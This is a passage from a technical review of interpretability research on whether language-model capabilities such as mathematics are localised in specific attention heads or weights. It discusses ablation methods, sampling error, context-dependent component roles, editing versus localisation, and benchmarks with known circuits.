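| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) | 61.2 | 27.7 (71%) | 3.7 |
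| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) | 21.8 | 17.4 (60%) | 1.8 |

For comparison, removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 6.0 points on GSM8K and by less than 3 on every other test. Replacing the selected mathematics heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros still caused a 36.3-point drop, so losing a constant offset explains little of the damage.

As with MathNeuro, general damage to the model's writing could look like a loss of mathematics. Bair and colleagues checked for this in the larger Llama models with a set of sums on which the model only has to choose an answer. Removing the GSM8K heads still lowered the score from 85.3 to 25.1 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.3 to 14.7 in the 3B model. They did not run a similar check for code, swearing or rhyming. The results for individual datasets also don't show how removing the code heads affects mathematics, or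 the reverse.

The average over the general tests also obscures some damage. Removing the code heads from Qwen2.5 7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4 to 71.3, although the average fell by only 3.7 points. The swearing results are the least stable. They come from 12 prompts, and the loss in Qwen2.5 14B had a standard deviation of 30.2 points, almost as large as the loss.

Where the heads lie depends on the capability and the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads near the middle of the network, in blocks 15 and 16 (counting from zero), account for most of the mathematics result. Removing just these two lowered the score by 35 points. In an earlier study of arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Bair and colleagues found further evidence that the middle blocks matter when they ran a different search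 method, ProxySPEX, on only the 96 heads of blocks 14 to 16. Removing the five heads it selected lowered the score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for the heads their own method selected from all 1,024.

A single head in block 11 was enough to remove 81.8 per cent of the swear words. Every search method tested selected the same head in block 0 for rhyming. In Qwen2.5 7B, which had the largest loss in mathematics, four of the five mathematics heads were in the first two blocks, and one of these was also selected for rhyming. The mathematics heads were not at the same depth in all the models.

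Some selected heads also share components. In all six models, heads are arranged in groups, and the heads within each group share key and value projections but differ in their queries. Three of the five heads that Bair and colleagues found for sums in Llama 3.2 1B belong to one such group. The task may depend on the information these heads share, in which case counting them as three overstates the number of mechanisms.

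### Universal heads

The searches for several tasks selected some of the same heads. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the task lists. All three Llama models and two of the Qwen models had universal heads, always in the first two blocks. Removing head 29 of block 1 from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its GSM8K score from 78.5 to 1.2 and its scores on both code tests to zero. Without this head, the model repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems, and on MBPP it always wrote the same function for checking whether a number is prime.

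These heads seem to support general functions that many tasks require. Another head, in block 0, attends almost entirely to the start-of-text marker. Bair and colleagues suggest it may help create attention sinks.

"Universal" is too strong a word, though. Head 31 of block 1 is on the list because removing it ruined performance on both mathematics tests and lowered HellaSwag by 47.8 points. But MMLU fell by only 0.2, and rhyming didn't suffer at all. A researcher who tested this head only on GSM8K and MMLU, one of the pairs of tasks that Christ and colleagues used, would have mistaken it for a nearly perfect mathematics head, because removing it lowered GSM8K by 77.2 points and barely changed MMLU.

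Universal heads may also explain why Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a circuit that includes one universal head will damage many tasks, whatever else the circuit contains. Bair and colleagues' sets look more specific partly because the researchers excluded universal heads first.

### Model size

The table only partly supports Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, which they base on larger models losing more points when five heads were removed. Llama 3.1 8B lost more points in mathematics than the 1B model (40.6 against 22.8), but it started from a higher score and lost a smaller share of it (52 per cent against 69). Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the fewest points. That model scored 45.8 on GSM8K before any removal, less than the 3B model's 63.5, which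 suggests that its score reflects some problem with the form of its answers as well as its mathematics.

Five heads are about 1 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.3 per cent of those in Qwen2.5 14B. If removing five heads lowered both models' scores by the same proportion, that would be a sign of stronger localisation in the larger model. Whether localisation grows with model size depends on whether one measures the loss in points, as a share of the original score, or relative to the share of heads removed.

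Transfer between datasets is better evidence for an effect of model size. In the 8B and 3B Llama models, the lists of heads selected for GSM8K and for sums share two heads, and removing the GSM8K heads damages both tasks. In the 1B model, the lists share no heads, and removing the GSM8K heads lowers the score on sums only from 51.7 to 49.7. The smallest model seems to have heads that matter for GSM8K but not for arithmetic in general.

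A second difference appeared on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. In the 3B model, removing one head in block 0 lowered scores by 41.1 points in biology, 20.3 in chemistry, 15.1 in cybersecurity and 36.7 on MMLU, leaving all four close to chance. The 1B model has a similar head. Bair and colleagues call these knowledge-based multiple-choice heads and think they serve a question format, because WMDP and MMLU have almost the same layout. The score on ARC Challenge, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed, which supports this reading. If it is right, a search for "biology heads" in the small models would have found heads that serve the question format.

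### How both maps can be right

Christ et al. and Bair et al. both studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, so the locations they found can be compared directly. The weights MathNeuro selects are spread across all 16 blocks. The five heads Bair et al. selected for GSM8K are in four blocks, with two in block 5 and one each in blocks 6, 8 and 15. Removing them lowers the GSM8K score from 32.9 to 10.1. Setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as zeroing the columns of the output projection that receive it. For five heads in this model, that is about 655,000 weights, or 0.05 per cent of the parameters, compared with 1.84 per cent for MathNeuro.

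Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model adding two numbers from different places in the prompt needs attention heads to carry them to the position where it produces the answer. If only a few heads do this, removing them leaves the model unable to answer correctly, even if every other weight is intact. The weights that detect the numbers beforehand and compute with them afterwards can still be spread over many blocks.

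Weights spread across many blocks can be necessary together even when no single block's share is. If zeroing the selected weights in one block preserves 90 per cent of the useful signal, the model might cope with the loss. But if each of 16 blocks preserves only 90 per cent of the signal it receives, 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent, is left at the end. MathNeuro's pruning result is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with most of the damage coming from the removal of a few selected weights in critical heads. Counting the selected weights in the heads that Bair and colleagues found would help to decide between the two explanations.

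The head search also cannot show that attention matters more than the MLPs, since it never removed an MLP neuron. A task's heads are not sufficient either, since the model performed poorly in preliminary experiments when Bair and colleagues kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

### The same heads under different instructions

Both maps give each part one label, such as "mathematics". Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, show why one label may be too few. Their prompts describe three possible arrows between three invented names, A→B, B→C and A→C, and state which are present. For the same facts, one instruction asks whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another asks whether the direct arrow from A to C is present.

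In each of five models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, researchers chose three heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3). They measured one head's influence on another by pushing the earlier head's output a fixed distance in both directions along a chosen line and recording how far the later head's output moved. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled H1's influence on H3, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and changed its influence on H2 from −0.0145 to 0.0010. The weights were the same for both questions, so a head's effect on later parts is not a fixed property of the head.

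In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept even the written instruction fixed. They computed the average difference in activations before block 12 between prompts that asked about the first fact and prompts that asked about the second. They then added this difference to the activations of a prompt that asked about the first fact, starting at the part of the instruction that names the fact. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit and its reverse made the model answer the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differ. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

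The heads also switched. The table shows the mean squared distance between each head's output with a fact absent and its output with that fact present. The written instruction always asks about fact 1.

| Model and head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
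| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

The four heads are better described as responding to whichever fact the task requires than as heads for fact 1, although a researcher who had only the unedited prompts could reasonably have chosen the second label. Even the better description may overstate what they do, because changing the relevant fact also changes the correct answer, and Mohapatra and Bassett measured the heads at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give that answer. Once earlier blocks have worked out the answer, any later head that receives it will respond to the relevant fact. This would explain why the switch was not limited to the chosen heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a shift towards the other fact, the median head in the last third of the blocks after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85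 in Qwen.

None of these heads was a bottleneck by itself. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored H2 or H3 to its pre-edit output, they recovered between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of the edit's effect on the answer. A head can therefore respond almost entirely to one fact and still contribute little that other parts don't also supply.

The result of a further test is harder to explain by the answer alone. In versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on such graph problems, each prompt asked whether two arrows were both present, and the same change was added to H2's output each time. When the arrow represented by the change could affect the answer, the mean squared response in H3 was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. The correct answer to every original prompt was "false", so the difference came from the surrounding facts.

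These are artificial tasks, closer to each other than mathematics is to history, and the detailed results concern a few chosen heads in two models. The results are compatible with the finding that some heads are far more important for mathematics than for the general tests, but they limit what the label "mathematics head" can mean. The head in Llama 3.1 8B that attends to the second number in a sum might do the same job when the model has to find the second name in a list or the later of two dates. None of Bair and colleagues' general tests isolates such a skill, so the head could appear specific to mathematics in their tests even if its role is to fetch an item that the instruction makes relevant.

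Activation covariance can stay the same when a head changes role. Suppose a head outputs v when the relevant fact is present and zero when it is absent, and each fact is present in half of the prompts. Over N prompts, the sum of xxᵀ, where x is the head's output, is (N/2)·vvᵀ under both instructions, although the head follows fact 1 under the first and fact 2 under the second. The measured responses are close to this pattern in size. Gemma's H2 had a response of 81.6 to the relevant fact before the edit and 83.5 to the newly relevant fact after it.

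## How reliable an isolated component is

The heads that Mohapatra and Bassett studied change role with the instruction, so a label based on one set of prompts may be wrong for another. The sample may also be too small, the researchers may have picked the best of several settings, the ablation may do damage of its own, or other parts of the model may make up for the ablated one. These problems need different tests, and a component that passes one can still fail the others.

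### Repeatability

Christ and colleagues checked whether MathNeuro selects the same weights when it is run on different samples of data. They drew two random subsets of the mathematics and comparison datasets, ran the method on each, and counted the weights that both runs selected. They did this five times for each of five sample sizes, from 1 to 1,000. With 100 or more samples, roughly 95 per cent of the selected weights were the same in both runs.

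We should expect a high overlap whatever the selected weights do. The model's weights are the same in every run, so only the channel norms in MathNeuro's score can differ, and each norm, computed over thousands of tokens, should vary little. Both subsets also come from the same datasets, with the same templates, digits and worked solutions. If MathNeuro compared questions in capital letters with the same questions in lower case, it would probably select much the same "capital-letter weights" in every run. The 95 per cent overlap therefore shows that sampling error is small, but not that the weights are specific to mathematics.

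Two other comparisons would be more informative. The first is between selections from different datasets. If the selected weights are used for mathematics, the selections from GSM8K and MATH should share many more weights with each other than either shares with a selection from number-heavy text that needs no calculation. The second is a null test that treats one half of GSM8K as the task and the other half as the comparison. Any weights left after filtering were selected by chance. Chance can select many weights. With a single sample from each dataset, Christ and colleagues found more "math-specific" weights than with any larger sample, which they attribute to randomness.

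*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar mix of stability and dependence on the data for units selected as serving theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning in 20 models. It found that the results were reproducible in ten-fold cross-validation, which selects units on nine tenths of the material and tests them on the rest, but that using different test material may lead to different units. Any two of the ten selection samples share eight ninths of their items, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate halves.

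Different selections can also have similar effects. The lists of mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B agreed poorly with a head-by-head search, but the drop in GSM8K score was fairly stable, averaging 40.6 points with a standard deviation of 6.8. With 300 evaluations instead of 100, the average drop rose to 52.4 points and the standard deviation fell to 3.9. The stability of both the list and the effect is worth reporting.

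### Sampling error and the choice of setting

Christ and colleagues tested every model on the same 200 GSM8K questions. For a model that answers 35 per cent of them correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error in one run is

1.96 · √(0.35 · 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions it would be 2.6 points. The collapse after pruning is far larger than either margin, but the gain of 3 to 6 points from strengthening the selected weights is not.

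Because both versions of a model answer the same questions, we can compare them more precisely question by question. Suppose that, on 200 questions, the strengthened model corrects 18 of the original's wrong answers and gets 12 wrong that the original got right. The net gain is 6 answers, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 · √30 / 200, or 5.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Christ and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with new samples for selecting weights, but kept the same test questions. Averaging the five runs reduces the error from the selection samples, but not the error from the choice of 200 questions.

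Reporting the best of several settings biases the result upward. If eight settings had no effect and their errors were independent, with a standard error of 2.7 points, the best would show an average gain of 1.42 · 2.7, or about 3.8 points. The real settings share test questions and many weights, so their errors are correlated and the bias should be smaller. But Christ and colleagues tried several scaling factors as well as eight proportions of weights, which makes a large gain by chance more likely.

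In the pruning experiments, the choice of setting can make the damage to other tasks look smaller than it is. For Llama 3.2 1B, the drop in GSM8K accuracy levelled off when MathNeuro used the top 5 per cent of weights. Accuracy began to recover beyond 10 per cent, but the reported setting was 15 per cent. Christ and colleagues don't define "best performance", their criterion for choosing the setting, but they cannot have judged it by the drop in mathematics alone. If they also considered RACE and MMLU, the reported damage to those two tasks is likely to be among the lowest of the eight settings.

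The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Christ and colleagues did part of this when they repeated the pruning experiments on 700 MATH questions with the settings they had used for GSM8K. Math performance collapsed again, with little effect on RACE and MMLU. For the strengthening experiments, they searched for new settings on MATH, so they did not check those gains this way.

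### Changes in the prompt

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023), an early study, showed how much the important components can vary between prompts for the same task. Variengien and Winsor gave Pythia-2.8b short stories followed by questions about the main character's name or job, the city, the season or the time of day. For each prompt, they measured every component's direct effect, which is the part of its contribution to the answer's score that doesn't pass through later components. They listed the components responsible for more than 3 per cent of the total and compared the lists.

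On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of their top components. When both prompts asked the same type of question, the overlap was 23 per cent for the city, 28 for the job, 33 for the name, 43 for the season and 56 for the time of day. Measurement noise explains little of this, because repeating the measurement on the same prompts and changing only the random comparison prompts gave an overlap of 83 per cent.

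Some attention heads contributed only when the answer was one particular city, Cusco for one head and Valencia for another. If every story in the task sample had taken place in Valencia, the second head would have looked as if it contributed for any city.

Results were more stable for whole layers. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last token, at a middle layer, from one prompt into another. The model then tended to answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the expected answer had at least 70 per cent of the correct answer's usual probability. A claim about a range of layers can therefore hold across prompts even when a claim about single heads does not. However, the component results come from one small model and cover only the last step of producing an answer.

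*RESCUE* (2026) provides newer evidence from models with specific errors. It searches for small sets of MLP weights whose removal corrects an error. When the prompts were reworded, a new search gave accuracy 53 points higher than reusing the original set in one case and 70 points higher in another. In a third case, involving percentages and risk, the gain was only four points because the original set already worked almost as well on the new wording. Accuracy after the new search was between 94 and 96 per cent in all four settings. How well a set of components transfers varies from case to case, so it has to be tested by selecting the set with one wording and measuring its accuracy with another. The two baselines are the same set's accuracy on the original wording and the accuracy of a set selected on the new wording.

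### What replaces a removed component

Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, with its mean, or with its output on another randomly chosen prompt, which is called resampling. These do different amounts of damage even when the component carries no information about the task. Let m be the component's mean output and S the centred covariance of its outputs. The average squared change is

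zero: ‖m‖² + trace(S)

mean: trace(S)

resampled: 2 · trace(S)

Suppose a channel equals 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half. The average squared change is 101 when its value is replaced with zero, 1 when it is replaced with the mean, and 2 when it is replaced with a resampled value. Resampling produces twice the change of mean replacement because the original value and its replacement vary independently. Almost all of the change from zeroing comes from removing the channel's mean of 10.

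The other two methods have drawbacks too. The mean in this example is 10, a value the channel never takes, so later layers receive an unfamiliar input. Resampling uses only real values, but half the time it leaves the value unchanged, and otherwise it adds wrong information instead of removing information. If all three methods cause a similar loss, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain it.

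Zeroing is a particular problem with MathNeuro, because its score is higher for weights whose removal changes a layer's output a lot. A simple correction would be to add W_ij · m_j to output i for every deleted weight W_ij, where m_j is the mean of channel j. This keeps the weight's average contribution and removes only the variation around it. Christ and colleagues used only zeroing, so we don't know how much of the collapse comes from losing these average contributions.

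*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* objects that zeroing the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found may do damage because it removes outliers, rather than because it removes a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so zeroing one of them can cause a squared change 400 times as large. The localiser's t statistic does not automatically favour units with large activations, but only a comparison with mean replacement, or with zeroing random units that have similarly large activations, would settle the question.

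The text used to compute the mean also matters. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every mathematics problem and 0 on everything else. Replacing its output with the mean over mathematics problems changes nothing, so the component seems unnecessary. Replacing it with the mean over general text removes the signal that the prompt is about mathematics. The first replacement removes only information that differs between problems, while the second also removes information they share.

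### Backups and fragile tasks

A component can be important even if removing it causes little damage, because later components may compensate. Suppose one head adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 4 when the first is removed, the total falls from 6 to 4. Ablation then measures an effect of 2, although the first head contributed 5. Normalisation can also compensate, because removing part of the residual stream changes its length and therefore the scale of whatever remains.

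Variengien and Winsor saw a possible case of compensation. They tried to make Pythia answer a different question by changing only where its attention heads attended, and the model gave the intended answer a probability of 0.14. When they instead replaced the residual stream at a middle layer, the probability was 0.69. With only the attention changed, the MLPs' direct contribution was 26 per cent lower than on a normal prompt containing the intended question. They speculate, but did not test, that late MLPs still had access to the original question and counteracted the change, a kind of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues had reported in 2023.

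To detect compensation, we can remove a component twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their original outputs. If the second loss is much larger, later components are making up for the missing one. We can also remove the component and its suspected backups together, which works even when a backup is always active and does not respond to the removal.

The opposite error is to mistake a general component for a specific one because one task is more fragile. Suppose removing a component that helps with every kind of text lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on a one-step task falls by the same amount, but accuracy on a task that requires 20 correct steps falls from 82 to 12 per cent (0.99²⁰ to 0.90²⁰). General damage could therefore lower GSM8K scores much more than MMLU scores. Guessing also keeps MMLU scores from falling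 much below 25 per cent.

One way to test whether a component is specific to mathematics is to compare removing it with damaging the model at random. Measuring the model's scores on mathematics and a second task as the random damage increases gives a curve of how far the second score usually falls when the mathematics score falls by a given amount. If the component is specific to mathematics, removing it should leave the second score well above that curve. The random damage has to be large enough to lower the mathematics score as much as removing the component does.

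### Whether location predicts where to intervene

Researchers often support a localisation by changing the model there and showing that its behaviour changes as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is also the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts it could complete correctly.

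To locate a fact, causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "the Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To change a fact, ROME makes a rank-one change to the down projection of one chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

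Edits were generally no more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

That comparison left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to restore the right answer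 to a prompt with a noisy subject, the goal closest to what tracing measures.

Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because information accumulates across layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the way every block adds to the residual stream. They conclude that finding where a model carries a fact and finding where to change it are different problems, not that tracing is wrong about where the information is.

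The reverse inference also fails. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model derived from LLaMA. Following an earlier method, they trained a classifier on each attention head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the best classifiers out of 1,024. They then shifted each selected head's output along the difference between its mean activations for true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful and informative than the same procedure did on random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

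This comparison was biased against the random heads because the selection and the edit both came from the same activations, so a head with a poor classifier also had a noisy direction for the edit. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training without a restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also worked as well, and none of the five had a good classifier.

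The result matters here because many methods use the same activation statistics to select components and to intervene on them. Feng and colleagues, for example, use a contrast between right and wrong answers to choose which channels to steer and in what direction. Their random channels may have done worse partly because the contrast gives a less reliable direction in those channels. A successful intervention shows that researchers can control a behaviour by changing a component, but the unmodified model may produce that behaviour elsewhere. The result does not directly undermine evidence from ablation, which tests whether a component is necessary.

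*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives little reason to expect localisation to be a reliable guide to which components to train. It compared training localised components with training random ones, using between 500 and 4,000 components. Accuracy was 0.71 to 0.76 with localised components and 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. At 3,000 to 3,500 components, which the paper treats as the best size, the localised set contained nearly 80 per cent of all the components available for selection.

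*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human supervisors' corrections to locate the computations behind AI agents' failures. In a comparison across five model families, editing the located parts was sometimes better than training the model to imitate the corrections, and one success was repeatable. But two proposed rules for predicting the outcome failed, and none of the low-compute measurements tested could predict it before training. For one model, the result changed with the random seed.

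### Benchmarks with a known answer

Localisation methods would be easier to judge if we knew where the right components were. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created two benchmarks for memorised text in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* In the first, INJ, they train a small, known set of weights to store a new piece of information, then check whether a method finds those weights. In the second, DEL, they remove the neurons that a method selects and measure how much the model forgets of a text it memorised in pre-training.

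INJ has a known answer, but the researchers chose where to put the information, and ordinary training may spread it more widely. DEL uses naturally memorised text but has no known answer. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), Chang and colleagues found that localisation methods can identify neurons that contribute to memorisation, but that removing them often affects other memorised texts too, so the neurons were necessary but not specific to one text. A later comparison, *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, found that most earlier removal methods, including Chang and colleagues', traded speed against effectiveness.

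*MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding circuits by how faithfully those circuits reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Methods that estimate effects from attribution and methods that train a mask did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Combining methods and adding regularisation, which discourages overfitting, brought notable gains. In both, circuits are scored without a known correct one to compare them with, so a high score doesn't rule out another circuit that would do as well.

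As of August 2026, no established way existed to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary language model, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). The study therefore uses InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial models. Its makers write a short program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and train a second transformer to do the same computation with more natural-looking weights. They know which parts of the second model perform which steps because the training enforces that correspondence.

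One could run MathNeuro or CorDA's decomposition on an InterpBench model and count how many of the selected components belong to the known circuit. However, InterpBench pairs each model with one task, so testing specificity would require models with at least two known circuits that share some parts. A method based on activation size should find the active parts of both circuits, but it would be harder to separate the circuits without discarding the parts they share.

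### A crossed design

For ordinary models, the best available test of specificity is to select components for two tasks, remove each set in turn, and measure performance on both tasks and a third after each removal. The test should also compare each selected set with random sets that have the same number of components in each layer and disturb the layer's output by about the same amount on the selected set's task. For MathNeuro, one could build a random set by swapping each selected weight for a random one from the same matrix with a similar mathematics score.

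The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two imaginary models. "Matched" means the average over random sets matched to the selected set.

| Removed | Model 1: maths | Model 1: facts | Model 1: reading | Model 2: maths | Model 2: facts | Model 2: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Mathematics set | 15 | 64 | 74 | 15 | 64 | 74 |
| Matched to mathematics set | 50 | 65 | 75 | 18 | 65 | 75 |
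| Facts set | 52 | 30 | 73 | 16 | 58 | 73 |
| Matched to facts set | 54 | 66 | 76 | 20 | 66 | 76 |

Removing the mathematics set has exactly the same effect in both models, so an experiment that removed only this set could not distinguish them. In model 1, removing it lowers the mathematics score by 45 points, while removing the matched sets lowers it by 10, which leaves 35 points that the size of the disturbance doesn't explain. On facts and reading, the difference from the matched sets is only 1 point. Removing the facts set lowers the facts score by 36 points more than removing its matched sets does, but lowers the mathematics and reading scores by only 2 and 3 points more. With 1,000 questions per task, each score has a margin of about 3 points, so the differences of 1 to 3 points could be zero.

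In model 2, mathematics performance collapses whichever set we remove. Removing the facts set lowers the mathematics score by 44 points and the facts score by only 12, and removing random sets lowers the mathematics score by 40 or more. Removing the mathematics set lowers it by just 3 points more than removing its matched sets does. The original result therefore reflects how easily mathematics performance is disrupted, and there is no good evidence that the mathematics set is specific to mathematics.

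Judging each set separately matters because the sum of the two sets' effects can be positive even if only one set is specific, as happened with the English and Chinese neurons in many of the models described earlier. It also helps if all three tasks have the same answer format and similar scores before removal, so that they differ less in fragility.

The next step is to test the selected sets of components on other datasets and formats. If ablating a set selected on GSM8K hurts performance on GSM8K but not on MATH, the set is probably used for something particular to GSM8K. If it hurts performance on both, but only in the template used for selection, the set is tied to that template. If it hurts performance on every mathematics dataset and also on looking up prices in a table, the set may be used for processing numerals rather than for calculation.

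Nineteen random sets per selected set would be a reasonable minimum. If a selected set were no different from its matched random sets, removing it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage of the 20. The design then needs 41 versions of the model: the intact one, two with a selected set removed and 38 with a random set removed. Testing each version on three tasks takes 123 evaluations per format, not many more than the 100 that Bair and colleagues used to find one set of heads.
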